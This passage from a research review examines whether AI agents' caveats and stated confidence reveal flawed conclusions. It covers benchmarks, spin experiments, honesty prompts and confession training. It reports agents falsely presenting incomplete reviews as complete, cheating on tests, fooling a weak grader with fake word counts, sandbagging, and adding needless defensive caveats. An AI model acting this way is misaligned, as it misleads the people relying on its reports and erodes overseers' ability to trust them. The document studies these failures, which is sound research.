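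A missed defect is also only a proxy for an unwarranted conclusion. An agent that finds three of the four defects in the payments service may still have good reason to advise against releasing it. An agent that reads 74 proofs and draws conclusions only about those 74 has not overstated its evidence, even if the others contain an error. The admission category includes both agents that narrowed their verdict in this way and agents that admitted a gap but approved everything anyway, so the ratio combines the two.

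In 1,200 additional runs, Smyth and colleagues either required six models to delegate work to subagents, which are separate model sessions that the main agent directs, or forbade them to do so. Candor and thoroughness varied widely by model. Without subagents, Claude Opus 5 admitted the gap in 25% of its incomplete reviews and found 70% of the defects, while GPT-5.6-sol admitted it in 4% and found 62%. Claude Sonnet 5 was the most candid of the three but the least thorough, admitting the gap in 39% of its incomplete reviews and finding 28% of the defects.

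Requiring agents to use subagents raised the share of defects found from 50% to 70%. But these agents still left 195 reviews incomplete and admitted it in only 12, while agents working alone admitted it in 66 of 342 incomplete reviews. An agent's work can improve even as its caveats become a less reliable sign of what it left undone.

Smyth and colleagues designed the tasks to make thorough review demanding, and refined them mainly by testing Claude Opus on them. The rates of incomplete and misleading reviews therefore don't generalize to all of agents' work.

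### Hedges and stated confidence

Agents can also express doubt by hedging the wording of a claim or giving a numerical confidence level. Most of the evidence on whether these expressions of doubt predict accuracy comes from short answers, which are easy to mark as right or wrong.

*Wrong with Confidence* (Sadi, Tasin and colleagues, 2026) asked five open-weight models 142 factual questions and recorded when they hedged without being asked to. The models hedged 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones. The likelihood ratio for an error is therefore about 2.2 when an answer is hedged and about 0.85 when it is not. As with admissions in OverclaimBench, a hedge is a moderate warning, but most errors come without one. The area under the curve for separating right from wrong answers was 0.56, barely better than the 0.5 expected from guessing.

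The researchers also asked each question with a crucial detail removed, such as "Of which tribe was this chief?" The models asked for clarification or declined to answer about a third of the time. When they did answer, their error rate rose from 39% to 52%. Hedges were also less informative on these questions, where the models were most likely to be guessing. The ratio fell from about 2.7 to 1.7, mainly because the models hedged twice as many of their right answers.

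Hedges can be more informative in a system designed to use them. *Don't Pick a Winner* (2026) describes a system that labels part of each answer as the model's own knowledge. When the system ran on a Qwen model, these statements were correct 80% of the time if the model wrote that it was confident, 42% if it wrote "likely" or "I believe", and 28% if it wrote "possibly" or "not sure". Wording like "possibly" or "not sure" was about four times as common in wrong answers as in correct ones, but it appeared in only 7% of the wrong answers. Two-thirds of all answers had no word expressing confidence or doubt.

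Numerical confidence has similar problems. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) tested question-answering agents from six labs and found that they gave 72% of their wrong answers a confidence of at least 80 out of 100, and only 9% a confidence below 50. GPT-5.6-sol gave almost all of its answers a confidence between 90 and 100. Those answers had an average confidence of about 98, but only about 82% of them were right.

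Subtracting 16 points would correct that average, but it wouldn't help a reader find the wrong answers, because nearly all the answers have about the same score. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) found that agents' confidence consistently exceeded their success rate but could still help rank their attempts. For long answers to scientific questions, *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (2026) found no correlation between stated confidence and accuracy in models trained to follow instructions. These models mostly gave the same few high scores, whether or not the answer was correct.

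There is even less evidence for whole reports. *Towards Trustworthy Report Generation* (2026) presents a research agent that estimates its confidence in individual claims as it writes, but acknowledges that it is hard to calibrate a report directly when there is no correct version to compare it with. Results for single facts may also be a poor guide to the conclusion, because a report can draw the wrong conclusion from hundreds of accurate, confident statements. In research on human writing, Herzenstein and colleagues found that the wording of abstracts did not improve predictions of which studies would replicate.

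### Needless caveats

Caveats become less informative when agents add them out of habit or because a prompt encourages them. In *Defensive Writing in GPT Models*, Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked twelve models to revise paragraphs from 20 computer science papers written before ChatGPT. They counted ungrounded qualifications, sentences that limit or question a claim without any basis in the material the model received.

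When the researchers asked only for polishing, the models added almost no ungrounded qualifications. Recent GPT models added many more when asked for a paragraph that would survive peer review, or just for scientific accuracy. GPT-6-astra's paragraphs contained 0.04 ungrounded qualifications per 100 words after one round of polishing and 1.87 after one round of self-review and revision. The evidence was identical, so the difference came from the request.

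The model saw only one paragraph of each paper, so an ungrounded qualification can still be correct. Two PhD students compared 60 ungrounded qualifications with the full papers. They agreed that 36 were redundant, 16 were warranted and 3 were wrong, and they disagreed about the other 5.

GPT-6-astra also retracted some of the original claims, and in this small sample its retractions were justified more often than its added caveats. Both students classed 18 changes as retractions, and agreed that 13 were warranted and 1 was unnecessary. None of the 18 retracted a claim that both students considered supported.

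The OverclaimBench counts can show how quickly caveats become less informative when agents add needless ones. Suppose the agents had added a routine caveat to 40% of the reports that admitted nothing, regardless of quality, and that readers could not distinguish it from a real admission. Sensitivity would rise from 22% to 53%, but the share of reported defects accompanied by a caveat would rise from 6.5% to 44%. The likelihood ratio would fall from 3.3 to 1.2. In one of Liao and colleagues' tests, GPT-6-astra put at least one ungrounded qualification in every discussion paragraph it wrote, so the mere presence of a caveat carried no information.

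Automated reviewers could make this worse. When Liao and colleagues had another model delete only the qualifications from 144 revised paragraphs, two AI reviewers scored the paragraphs an average of 0.82 points lower out of 10. Some of the drop may be due to lost content, since scores fell further when the model deleted more words. But a developer who used such scores to train models or select reports would probably reward caveats that readers don't need.

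Simply forbidding caveats can cause other problems. In *A Harness Reducing over-Defensive Writing in Agents by Isolating Objections*, Chang (2026) had GPT-6.1 Sol expand 25 short business drafts into formal reports. One draft set a target of cutting processing time from 14 days to five. The model added that delivering the technology alone would not show that the project had met its objectives, though nobody had claimed it would. An LLM assessor found 59 needless caveats of this kind across the 25 reports.

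An instruction to avoid defensive writing reduced the number of needless caveats to 7, but the assessor then found 51 unsupported facts in the reports, up from 2. Chang got better results by dividing the work among three agents. The first listed possible objections, the second picked those a reader was likely to raise, and the third wrote the report after seeing only those. These reports had 2 needless caveats and no unsupported facts, though the test was small and relied on a single model's assessment.

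A grader could reduce the dilution by counting only caveats about specific weaknesses. The grader would still miss problems in a report like the one on small firms, where the agent left out the fatal limitations. The agent also included a robustness check that looked rigorous but only varied the ranking's hand-set weights by 40%.

### The missing test

No study has yet directly tested whether caveats in agents' research reports predict unwarranted conclusions. To do so, researchers would need to judge whether each report's main conclusion is warranted without using the caveats, then compare the caveats in reports with warranted and unwarranted conclusions.

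The test would need full traces and judges who can see the experiments, the results and the conclusion, but not the limitations section or the agent's review of its own work. Human experts would have to check a sample of the judgements. Other people, who had not seen the verdicts, would classify every caveat as undercutting, bounding or general, and record where it appears and whether the agent corrected the conclusion. If they didn't record corrections, the test would again group cases where the agent corrected its conclusion with cases where it only disclosed a limitation.

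The researchers would also need many runs by each model on each task, some with sound conclusions and some with faulty ones, to separate the effect of a caveat from the difficulty of the task and the habits of the model. They should randomly vary whether the prompt asks for limitations, because asking for them can lead a model to add caveats.

The sample would not have to be very large. If 40% of faulty conclusions and 20% of sound ones came with a limitation that undercut them, a ratio of 2, about 80 conclusions of each kind would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The sample would need to be somewhat larger in practice because runs on the same task tend to resemble each other, and estimating the ratio separately for each model would require a sample of that size for every model.

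Part of the work could use existing data. Smyth and colleagues could calculate the ratio of an admission separately for each of their five tasks. Singha Roy and colleagues have already rated well over a thousand claims against their sources, so someone could return to those reports and record which claims came with a relevant limitation. That would test caveats about published evidence, but not caveats about experiments that agents ran themselves.

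## What readers take from a report that states both the flaw and the claim

A caveat protects readers only if they see it, understand it, connect it to the claim it affects, and lower their confidence in that claim enough. If each step succeeded 80% of the time, the caveat would protect 0.8⁴, or about 41%, of readers.

Many readers never see the caveat. *Caught in the Web of Words* (Yun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that clinicians are 2.4 times as likely to read an abstract as a full article. But ter Riet and colleagues found that the abstracts of medical papers rarely mention limitations. An obvious remedy is to include them.

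### Adding a limitation to the abstract

*Impact of adding a limitations section to abstracts of systematic reviews* (2014) describes a randomised trial of this remedy. The researchers chose 30 abstracts that favoured a treatment, all from systematic reviews, which gather and assess the existing studies on a question. For each abstract, they wrote a limitations section of about 27 words and put it just before the conclusion, which they left unchanged. They then asked 300 clinicians, who had all published clinical trials, to each read one abstract with or without the added section and rate their confidence in the results from 0 to 10.

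The average confidence rating was 4.4 with the limitations section and 4.6 without it. The confidence interval for the difference runs from −0.37 to 0.74, so the section probably didn't lower confidence by a full point, the effect the trial was designed to detect. Ratings of the conclusion's validity and the treatment's benefit barely differed either.

The clinicians may have had good reason not to react. Their confidence was already low, and about half had worked on a systematic review, so they may have assumed the usual weaknesses. The added sections mostly mentioned biased studies, unpublished results and inconsistent findings, which often weaken a conclusion without removing its support. By contrast, even an expert could not have guessed that the load-forecasting agent's network had failed to train. The trial didn't test a limitation that specific, which might have changed more minds.

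### Changing the conclusion

Experiments on spin test the effect of rewriting the claim itself. In Boutron and colleagues' *Impact of Spin in the Abstracts of Articles Reporting Results* (2014), 300 clinicians each read an abstract of a cancer trial with a nonsignificant primary outcome. Half read the published version, which contained spin, and half a version rewritten without it. *Effect of spin in the abstract of a randomised controlled trial* used the same approach with a single abstract, read by physiotherapists in India.

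*Three randomized controlled trials evaluating the impact of “spin” in health news* (Boutron, Haneef and colleagues, 2019) tested patients and caregivers from an online health community. *Influence of overstated abstract conclusions on clinicians* (Shinohara, Aoki and colleagues, 2017) tested primary care doctors in Japan. In every experiment, readers used a scale from 0 to 10 to rate either the treatment's benefit or how likely it was to benefit patients.

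| Readers | What they read | Increase in rating with spin (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| 300 clinicians | Abstracts of cancer trials | 0.71 (0.07 to 1.35) |
| 128 physiotherapists | One physiotherapy abstract | 1.8 (0.8 to 2.8) |
| 300 patients and caregivers | News about animal or laboratory studies | 1.7 (1.0 to 2.3) |
| 300 patients and caregivers | News about early trials without randomisation | 1.8 (1.0 to 2.5) |
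| 300 patients and caregivers | News about randomised trials | 2.3 (1.4 to 3.2) |
| 622 primary care doctors | Abstracts of psychiatric trials | 0.07 (−0.28 to 0.42) |

The clinicians who read the spun cancer abstracts also rated the trials as less rigorous. They seem to have noticed a problem, yet on average they still thought the treatment more beneficial than the other group did. This suggests that readers can recognise a weakness and still give it too little weight.

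The news experiments are further evidence of this. The researchers rewrote the stories to remove the spin and add cautions. For animal or laboratory studies, the standard caution was that fewer than 1% of drugs tested this way are approved for patients. People who read the rewritten stories about such studies still gave the treatment an average of 5.8 out of 10, on a scale from "very unlikely" to "very likely". That score is hard to reconcile with fewer than 1 in 100, even though it doesn't mean a 58% chance. Because the rewriting changed both the claims and the cautions, the experiments can't show how much each contributed.

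The Japanese doctors were the exception. Shinohara and colleagues changed only the conclusion of each abstract, and both versions reported the primary outcome plainly. Doctors rated the treatment about the same in both versions, but rated the overstated conclusions 0.97 points less valid. They apparently noticed that those conclusions didn't match the results and relied on the results.

This is the best evidence that disclosure can protect readers, but the overstatements were often mild. Two of the five "overstated" conclusions disclosed a failure. According to one, the treatment did "not alleviate" menopausal symptoms such as hot flushes but might slightly improve sleep, insomnia and depression. The doctors could also read the contrary result a few lines above the claim, whereas the load-forecasting agent put its admission at the other end of the file.

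A number may not be enough to alert readers. Jankowski, Boutron and Clarke (2022), in *Influence of the statistical significance of results and spin on readers' interpretation*, invented a trial of two back-pain drugs, Naranex and Bulofil, and analysed the answers of 297 people, most of them health students. Two versions of the abstract reported the same 1.31-point advantage for Naranex, with a P value of 0.06. One version stated in words that the difference was not statistically significant, while the other stated that Naranex had improved patients' condition and highlighted favourable subgroups.

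Readers rated, from 1 to 7, how strongly they agreed that Naranex was better. The median was 1 for the plain version and 6 for the spun one. The spun version overstated the evidence, and most of its readers agreed with the claim even though they were shown the P value. The plain version seems to have misled people in the other direction, since the result weakly favoured Naranex and didn't justify strong disagreement. When the P value was 0.04, the median was 7 with or without spin.

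An author who wants readers to notice a failed comparison should therefore state the failure in words, next to the claim. An R² of 0.076 would alert a specialist, but many other readers would need the sentence "the network did not train, so this comparison shows nothing."

None of these experiments varied the limitation and the conclusion separately. To do that, researchers could give readers four versions of a report, with or without a limitation that undercuts the original conclusion, and with either that conclusion or a corrected one. They could then measure how much disclosing the limitation helps readers by itself, compared with correcting the conclusion.

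### Caveats in science news

In *Caveats in science-based news stories communicate caution without lowering interest*, Bott, Bratton and colleagues (2019) found little reason for the fear of boring readers that leads some writers to leave caveats out. In their first experiment, people read short science stories with no caveat, a general caveat calling for more research, or a specific caveat that also gave a reason for caution. One group then rated how confident the researchers seemed, from 0 to 100, and another rated how interesting the story was.

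General caveats made the researchers seem about 14 points less confident, and specific caveats made them seem about 19 points less confident. Readers' interest changed by less than half a point. In a follow-up, people found the stories just as easy to understand with caveats as without. Journalism students in a mock newsroom considered press releases with caveats just as newsworthy as those without.

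The question about confidence was "How confident do you think the researchers are in their findings?" Readers can correctly answer that the researchers sound cautious and still believe the finding themselves. So the experiments show that people notice caveats, but not that caveats change what people believe about the world.

People also reacted to caveats that placed no limit on the finding. In one story about testosterone and empathy, the "caveat" was that the hormone also increased activity in a brain area whose function is debated. Nonsense caveats like this made the researchers seem about 6 points less confident. The same material had no such effect when Bott and colleagues introduced it as an exciting development, so readers were responding partly to the label "caveat".

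Bott and colleagues found that a specific reason for caution lowered perceived confidence by only about 5 points more than a general call for further research. They didn't test fatal flaws, which might produce a larger reaction. Still, a reader who responds mainly to the tone of caution will treat "the baseline did not train" much like "future work should use more datasets", which is a problem for reports that mix serious flaws with routine disclaimers.

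The order of the text may matter too. Bott and colleagues describe experiments in which people read that gas cylinders in a closet had caused a fire, and later that the closet was empty. Many still mentioned the cylinders when asked about the cause. A report that opens with a result and retracts it at the end follows the same order. The load-forecasting agent never told readers to disregard the 22.4%, so they had even less help in giving up the claim.

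Caveats can also improve the author's reputation without affecting belief in the claim. Torres Vera's *Hitting the brakes on the hype train* summarises a study by Chelsea Ratcliff and Rebekah Wicke. In that study, calling research certain or uncertain had little effect on trust, but readers saw researchers who disclosed uncertainty themselves as more objective. *Preprints in COVID-19 news coverage* (2025) reports that disclosing uncertainty usually has neutral or positive effects on the public, but that studies of COVID-19 science often found lower trust in expert guidance. A reader who trusts an author more for admitting a flaw could give the flawed conclusion more weight.

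### Disclosed conflicts of interest

Professional advisers often have to disclose that they would profit if a client followed their advice. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, report that this can backfire because clients don't discount the advice enough and advisers exaggerate more once they have disclosed the conflict.

Suppose a client has to guess the value of a jar of coins that really holds $18, and the adviser earns more if the guess is high. Without disclosure, the adviser says $21 and the client believes it. With disclosure, the adviser says $25 and the client subtracts $2. The client now guesses $23, which is $5 too high instead of $3. (These figures are invented, but researchers do use jars of coins in such experiments.)

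*When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain et al., 2011) further examines two reasons advisers may exaggerate. One is moral licensing, in which advisers feel entitled to exaggerate because they have warned the client. The other is strategic exaggeration, in which they raise their figure because they expect the client to discount it.

Later research is mixed. Deck and Tracy, in *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, studied advisers with reputations to protect. They concluded that mandatory disclosure can still make matters worse and may be unnecessary when advisers compete for clients. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, note that laboratory experiments have produced conflicting results on whether disclosure helps. They argue that it works best in experiments that make it unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying on purpose.

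It is easier to know how far to discount a broken experiment than a biased adviser's recommendation, because a client can't tell how much a commission changed the advice. When readers learn that an experiment gives no evidence, they should return to the confidence they had in its conclusion before reading about it. Someone who only becomes "a bit more careful" about the load-forecasting result has discounted it too little.

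These experiments don't show that AI agents exaggerate after disclosing a flaw. But an agent could do so without feeling morally licensed. If its training rewards a limitations section or its instructions require one, it can include one and still make the abstract as impressive as possible. A developer could test this by telling a random half of agents, before they write their abstracts, that the report must list its limitations. If those agents made stronger claims than the others from the same results, the requirement would be doing harm.

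### People reading hedged AI answers

People rely less on an AI answer when it expresses doubt. In a 2024 experiment by Sunnie Kim and colleagues, 404 people answered medical questions, some with help from a fictional AI search engine. When the engine's answers included first-person hedges such as "I'm not sure, but...", people had less confidence in the system and agreed with it less often. Their own answers also became more accurate, apparently because they followed fewer of the system's wrong answers, though they still followed some. Impersonal hedges such as "It's not clear, but..." had weaker effects that were not statistically significant.

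This experiment is stronger evidence than the news experiments that caveats can protect readers, because it measured what people did with the answers as well as how cautious the system sounded. But each hedge appeared in a short answer to a single question. In a long report, readers may have to remember an admission from one section and apply it to a claim in another. The experiment doesn't show whether people do this, or whether they would act differently if an agent disclosed that its own experiment had failed.

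The results suggest that a disclosure is more useful when it makes clear who is unsure and about what. For example, "Baseline performance may affect the comparison" is easier to ignore than "Our network did not train, so I can't tell you which model is better."

### Language models as readers

The first reader of a report is often another language model, which summarises it for a person. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original scientific texts. They looked for three changes that broaden a conclusion: dropping a quantity, putting a past-tense result in the present tense, and turning a finding into a recommendation. For example, "the treatment helped 60% of participants" might become "the treatment helps patients".

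The models' summaries of full medical articles had nearly five times the odds of containing such broad conclusions as human experts' summaries of the same articles. Asking for accuracy didn't help. Broad conclusions appeared in 20 of 100 medical abstracts, in 65 of ChatGPT-4o's summaries of them when the prompt simply asked for a summary, and in 80 when the prompt told the model to avoid inaccuracies. Summaries by the three Claude models did not differ significantly from the original abstracts.

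Peters and Chin-Yee compared the summaries with the original texts, so a conclusion broader than the original's may still be true. They also examined how the summaries stated results, not whether the summaries kept the statements of limitations. The newest models they tested date from early 2025, and current ones may do better. But the problem persisted in 2026, when Singha Roy and colleagues found that all seven research systems they tested materially overstated some of their conclusions.

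Spin in a text can also sway a model that reads it. Yun and colleagues gave 22 models the 30 pairs of abstracts from Boutron and colleagues' cancer experiment and asked them to rate the treatment's benefit. Spin raised the models' ratings by an average of 3.38 points out of 10, compared with 0.71 for the clinicians.

Part of this difference may be reasonable. The rewritten abstracts state that the treatment "was not more effective", and some report different outcomes from the originals, so the two versions do not always deserve the same rating. The clinicians may also have relied less on the wording because they had outside knowledge. But the abstracts in each pair describe the same trial, and a gap of more than three points suggests that the models relied heavily on how the trial was presented.

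The models did this even when they could recognise spin. Claude 3.5 Sonnet correctly classified 97% of the abstracts as spun or not, and even the models that were good at this task were more affected by spin than the clinicians. Newer papers, such as *Detecting Spin in Clinical Trials with Large Language Models* (2026) and *Large Language Models for Supporting Clear Writing and Detecting Spin*, also study how models detect spin. Yun and colleagues' results show why a model that detects spin well may still write a misleading summary.

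They also tested something close to a caveat for a machine reader, by telling the models whether each abstract contained spin.

| What the models had to do | Effect of spin, cancer abstracts | Effect of spin, second set |
|---|---|---|
| Rate the benefit | 3.38 | 1.99 |
| Rate it after receiving their own earlier verdict on spin | 2.59 | 2.00 |
| Rate it after receiving the correct verdict | 1.94 | 1.05 |

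A correct warning removed 43% of the effect in the cancer abstracts and 47% in the second set, which contained 150 abstracts on other medical subjects. The models' own verdicts helped less in the first set and not at all in the second, perhaps because their verdicts there were less accurate. (A model, GPT-4o, also wrote the unspun versions in the second set, so the two sets aren't strictly comparable.)

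Asking a model to look for spin and then rate the benefit within the same answer reduced the effect in the cancer abstracts to 1.14, but helped less in the second set. The improvement suggests that models use a warning better when they have to work it out just before judging the claim. An agent that summarises a report could first identify the most serious limitation, decide how it affects the conclusion, and then write the summary.

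Yun and colleagues also had the models rewrite the abstracts in plain language, then had three models rate the treatments based on those versions. Spin in the original abstracts still raised the ratings by 2.5 to 4.3 points, depending on the rating model. They didn't test lay readers, so we don't know how much the plain-language versions would mislead patients.

### From a limitations section to a decision

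Health news provides data on how well caveats and claims are preserved when findings are passed on. Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues (2016), in *Exaggerations and Caveats in Press Releases and Health-Related Science News*, found a suitable caveat about cause and effect in only 62 of 428 press releases. Adams, Challenger and colleagues (2019), in *Claims of causality in health news*, tried to increase the number by suggesting changes to a random subset of 312 press releases from nine UK press offices. Some suggestions corrected how strongly the release claimed cause and effect. Others added a sentence on whether the study could show cause and effect, such as a warning that observational data on wine drinkers can't establish that wine caused their higher cancer risk.

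When a press release contained a caveat, 20% of the resulting news stories included one too, compared with almost none when it didn't. News stories kept corrected claims more often than they kept caveats. The main claim matched the strength of the evidence in 67% of stories based on a press release whose main claim also did, and in 39% of the rest. Press releases with caveats received no less coverage.

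These figures compare press releases by their final content, which the press offices partly decided, so other differences between the releases could have contributed. In the randomised comparison, the sentence appeared in 15% of stories when the researchers had set out to include it in the release and 10% when they hadn't, a difference that chance could explain. That comparison could easily have missed a real effect, because many press offices added caveats without being asked and others rejected the suggestions.

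Exaggerated claims seem to spread more reliably than caveats. *Misrepresentation of Randomized Controlled Trials in Press Releases and News Coverage* followed 41 trials from the abstract to the news. Of the 17 abstracts with spin, 16 led to a press release and news stories with the same spin. Of the 24 without it, only three led to a press release with spin.

Suppose a building manager is deciding whether to replace a neural network with a simple forecasting model. The manager is 40% confident that the simple model is at least as good, and switching is worthwhile only above 60%. An assistant summarises the load-forecasting report and includes the 22.4% improvement, which raises the manager's confidence to 80%. If assistants drop caveats as often as journalists do, four in five managers will never learn that the neural network in the report was broken.

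The fifth manager reads that the network did not train, so their confidence should return to 40%. But if the manager discounts the result only as much as Yun and colleagues' models did after a correct warning about the cancer abstracts, confidence falls from 80% to about 63%, which reverses only 43% of the 40-point rise. All five managers switch, including the one who read the caveat. If the agent had instead written in its abstract that it could draw no comparison with deep networks, the assistant would not have passed on a 22.4% improvement, and all five would have kept the network they had.

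## What makes an agent change its conclusion

The building manager would have made a better decision if the load-forecasting agent had corrected its abstract. An agent that can describe a flaw might not correct it for at least three possible reasons. Its workflow may have no step for revising the report after the self-review, its training may have rewarded work that looks successful, or it may be imitating human authors, who often list limitations and keep their conclusions. More than one of these explanations could be true, but each predicts something different.

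### Workflow, reward or imitation

If the workflow is why agents leave unsupported conclusions standing, they should correct those conclusions once they are told to act on a review. AutoResearchEval fits this explanation because its instructions call for a review but not a revised abstract.

But telling an agent to revise may not be enough. In *AppliedScientist*, Vats, Sharma and colleagues (2026) had an agent revise 30 machine-learning papers, 25 of which a conference had rejected. The agent could change the code, run new experiments and rewrite the text. Over five rounds, the papers' scores rose much more when an AI reviewer commented on each draft than when the agent received the same self-review instruction every time. However, the same reviewer also gave the scores, which favours the papers it guided.

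If training causes agents to overstate their results, they should do it most when success is difficult and a grader can't easily check the work. Smyth and colleagues suggest two ways training could have this effect. Graders who see only the final report may prefer one that claims success to one that admits a gap. Or the training tasks may have been so easy that models always did the work they reported, and so never learned that reporting work is different from doing it.

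There is some evidence for the reward explanation, though Smyth and colleagues did not test whether rewards caused the false claims. They note that OpenAI blamed false claims by an earlier model, o3, on graders that rewarded attempts that looked successful. OpenAI then trained models on impossible tasks and rewarded them for admitting failure. The GPT-5.6 models came out after that change, but their reports were misleading in 93.6% of incomplete reviews in OverclaimBench. Training on impossible tasks may not have generalized to tasks that are merely long.

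Agents often know about the problem. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) examined 467 episodes in which coding agents cheated on a task. In 454 of them (97%), the agent recognised in its reasoning that the test conflicted with the specification. Three of the models at least partly disclosed the conflict to the user in about 60% of their episodes.

That much disclosure is hard to explain by the simplest version of the reward explanation, since an agent rewarded only for looking successful would keep quiet about its limitations. Disclosure without correction makes more sense if graders reward both impressive results and the appearance of candour. They may well do so, because the AI reviewers in Liao and colleagues' study gave paragraphs lower scores after a model had removed the qualifications. But the agents in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* gave up marketable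 claims, so any pressure to keep such claims isn't always decisive.

If agents are imitating human authors, the limitations they report should resemble those in similar papers, whatever went wrong in the run. Their conclusions should also usually stay the same, as in most of the medical papers with limitations that ter Riet and colleagues examined. The evidence for this explanation is only indirect. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) asked models to predict their own behaviour from a description of a situation, and found a correlation of only 0.04 between their predictions and what they did. Less direct questions worked a little better, but the answers seemed to describe AI assistants in general. An agent could write its limitations in the same generic way.

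The report on small firms left out its fatal limitations, which fits the explanation that agents mostly copy what papers usually admit. The load-forecasting report fits less well, because the agent identified the defect in its own run. Researchers could test the explanation by asking people to match lists of limitations to the runs they came from. If agents are mostly copying, the lists should be hard to match.

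### Telling the model to be honest

The easiest remedy is to add a sentence to the prompt. Rocchia (2026) tested this in *A Concurrent Structured Record Mirrored the Prose It Accompanied*, using a scenario that Huang and colleagues had designed earlier that year. Rocchia published the plan, code and test cases before collecting the results.

The model receives a log of an agent's work and must answer a user's question. In the log, the agent runs one query and then a broader one. The tool accepts the broader query but never returns its results, and the user asks something that only those results can answer. For example, the agent might have sales figures for one region when the user asks about the whole country. The model should say that the answer isn't available yet. Rocchia used 100 such logs and paired each with a clean version in which the broader query returns its results.

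The model, GPT-5.6 Sol, could detect that data were missing, since it answered yes for every log when Rocchia asked directly. A Claude model then sorted GPT-5.6 Sol's ordinary answers into three groups.

| Addition to the prompt | Omitted the gap | Mentioned the gap but answered anyway | Declined to answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73 | 25 | 2 |
| "Be honest in your response." | 9 | 83 | 8 |
| Request for a structured list of findings | 78 | 18 | 4 |
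| Request for a structured record of findings and unresolved items | 70 | 26 | 4 |

The honesty instruction usually made the model disclose the gap but rarely stopped it from answering with the wrong data. In 83 of the 100 answers, the model disclosed the gap but did not correct its answer.

Even the count of eight refusals is probably too high. Rocchia checked the four logs in which the Claude judge recorded a refusal under the honesty instruction but not when the model was asked for unresolved items, and confirmed only one. In the other three, the model mentioned the gap and then used the old data, so at most five of the eight refusals are real. Because the judge was unreliable on this category, Rocchia draws no conclusion about which of the two requests produces more refusals.

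The instruction didn't seem to harm sound answers. The judge found no false claims of missing data in the 400 answers to the clean twins (100 per prompt version).

These results also suggest that the workflow is not a complete explanation. The load-forecasting agent wrote its review after its abstract, so it would have had to revise text it had already written. Rocchia's model had the whole log before it wrote anything, but it still answered the question. It may have treated honesty as requiring it to mention the problem, but not to reconsider whether to answer.

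An agent can also dismiss a doubt through its own reasoning. *Trilemma* (2026) studied agents whose task for an employee conflicted with telling the truth, and found that a short honesty instruction did not resolve the conflict. In the main experiment, 20 agents acknowledged that a claim was false and sent it anyway. Of these, 18 first dismissed their doubt through reasoning, and 12 came to treat the claim as true.

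Rocchia's structured record gave the model a place to list unresolved items. The model stated the gap there in 29 logs in a first run and 30 in a second, compared with 5 and 6 when the record had space only for findings. But it declared that nothing remained open in 71 and 70 of the logs. It declared the same for 99 and 100 of the clean twins, the matching logs with no gap. This declaration therefore has a likelihood ratio of about 0.7 for a gap, so a reader who was 50% confident that something was missing should still be about 42% confident after reading it.

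The record also contained no disclosure that was missing from the answer. In the second run, the gap appeared in 30 records, always alongside an answer that mentioned it, and was absent from the records of all 70 answers that omitted it. Rocchia recommends checking such declarations against the trace, where software can easily find a query that never returned.

The experiment covered one model and one scenario, with artificial logs. Rocchia was the only human rater and also developed the tool the record format came from. The longer record differed from the shorter one in many ways, so the space for unresolved items may not explain the whole difference in results.

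### Training models to confess

Researchers at OpenAI have trained models to write a confession after the main answer. The confession lists what a good answer should have achieved, assesses whether the main answer did so, and notes any uncertainties or judgement calls. In *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain that a judge model rewards the confession only for honesty. The model keeps the reward for its main answer even if it confesses that it cheated to earn it.

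Keeping the rewards separate removes a reason to hide the cheating. Suppose an honest attempt at a programming task succeeds 10% of the time, while cheating passes the grader 50% of the time, so training favours cheating. The model can still easily confess truthfully by pointing to the cheat, and the judge can easily check the confession. If the judge would accept a denial half the time and accepts an honest confession more often than that, training will favour confessing.

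Barak and colleagues describe a test of this idea in which a model had to write sentences of specified lengths. The judge grading the answers was bad at counting words, and the model learned to fool it by putting the required number after each sentence, whether or not the number was right. As training went on, the judge missed more of the failures in the main answers, but the model's confessions became nearly 100% accurate about those failures, even though the same weak judge graded them.

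The test also shows why confession training doesn't correct the main answer. The model learned to cheat and to confess in the same training run because both earned rewards. Barak and colleagues describe confessions as a way to report misbehaviour, not prevent it. With this training, the load-forecasting agent might have confessed more precisely that its comparison had failed and still opened its abstract with 22.4%.

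In a later analysis, Barak and colleagues compared confessions before and after training. When the model had misbehaved, training made it more likely to say that the misbehaviour had caused it to fail an objective, and less likely to say only that it was unsure. The model may have become more thorough, but not necessarily more honest. Results got worse on a test of sandbagging (deliberately performing badly). Most of the apparent misses were borderline cases in which the model admitted giving wrong answers but did not admit why.

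Models were also more likely to miss failures caused by real confusion than deliberate failures. This is a serious limitation for research agents. The particle-physics agents that gave a false explanation apparently believed it, so they would not have known there was anything to confess.

Other methods train self-reports differently. Li et al. (2026), in *Spilling the Beans*, fine-tuned models to admit their mistakes and then questioned them about hidden objectives. The questioning detected the objectives with an F1 score of 0.98, compared with 0 for models without the fine-tuning. *Split Personality Training* (2026) puts the honest reporter in a small add-on that is switched off while the model writes its main answer, so training the reporter can't change that answer.

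Self-reports can also contain false admissions. *Did you lie?* (2026) asked models about bad habits that nobody had trained into them. Llama 3.3 70B falsely confessed to four of these on 17.5% to 20% of the relevant questions, while two Qwen models did so on at most 2.5%. With errors like these, a developer who withdrew every conclusion a model confessed to getting wrong would also withdraw some sound ones.

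A confession can still lead to a correction if a later step acts on it, for example by sending each failed objective back for more work. Developers would have to be careful about doing this during training, because if the model lost its reward for the main answer by confessing a flaw, training would again encourage it to deny the flaw.

### A second reviewer

A different model can also criticise the work. Tanveer (2026) tested this in *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill*, using 100 olympiad mathematics problems with numerical answers. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite solved each problem once. A reviewer then saw the problem and the solution, but not the correct answer, and accepted the solution or rejected it with a critique. After a rejection, the original model had one chance to revise.

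| Reviewer | Correct final answers | Correct answers rejected (of 52) | Wrong answers repaired (of 48) | Tokens per problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52 | – | – | 668 |
| The same model | 58 | 18 | 9 | 2,207 |
| A mid-sized model from another family | 64 | 1 | 12 | 3,511 |
| A weak model | 52 | 0 | 0 | 1,353 |

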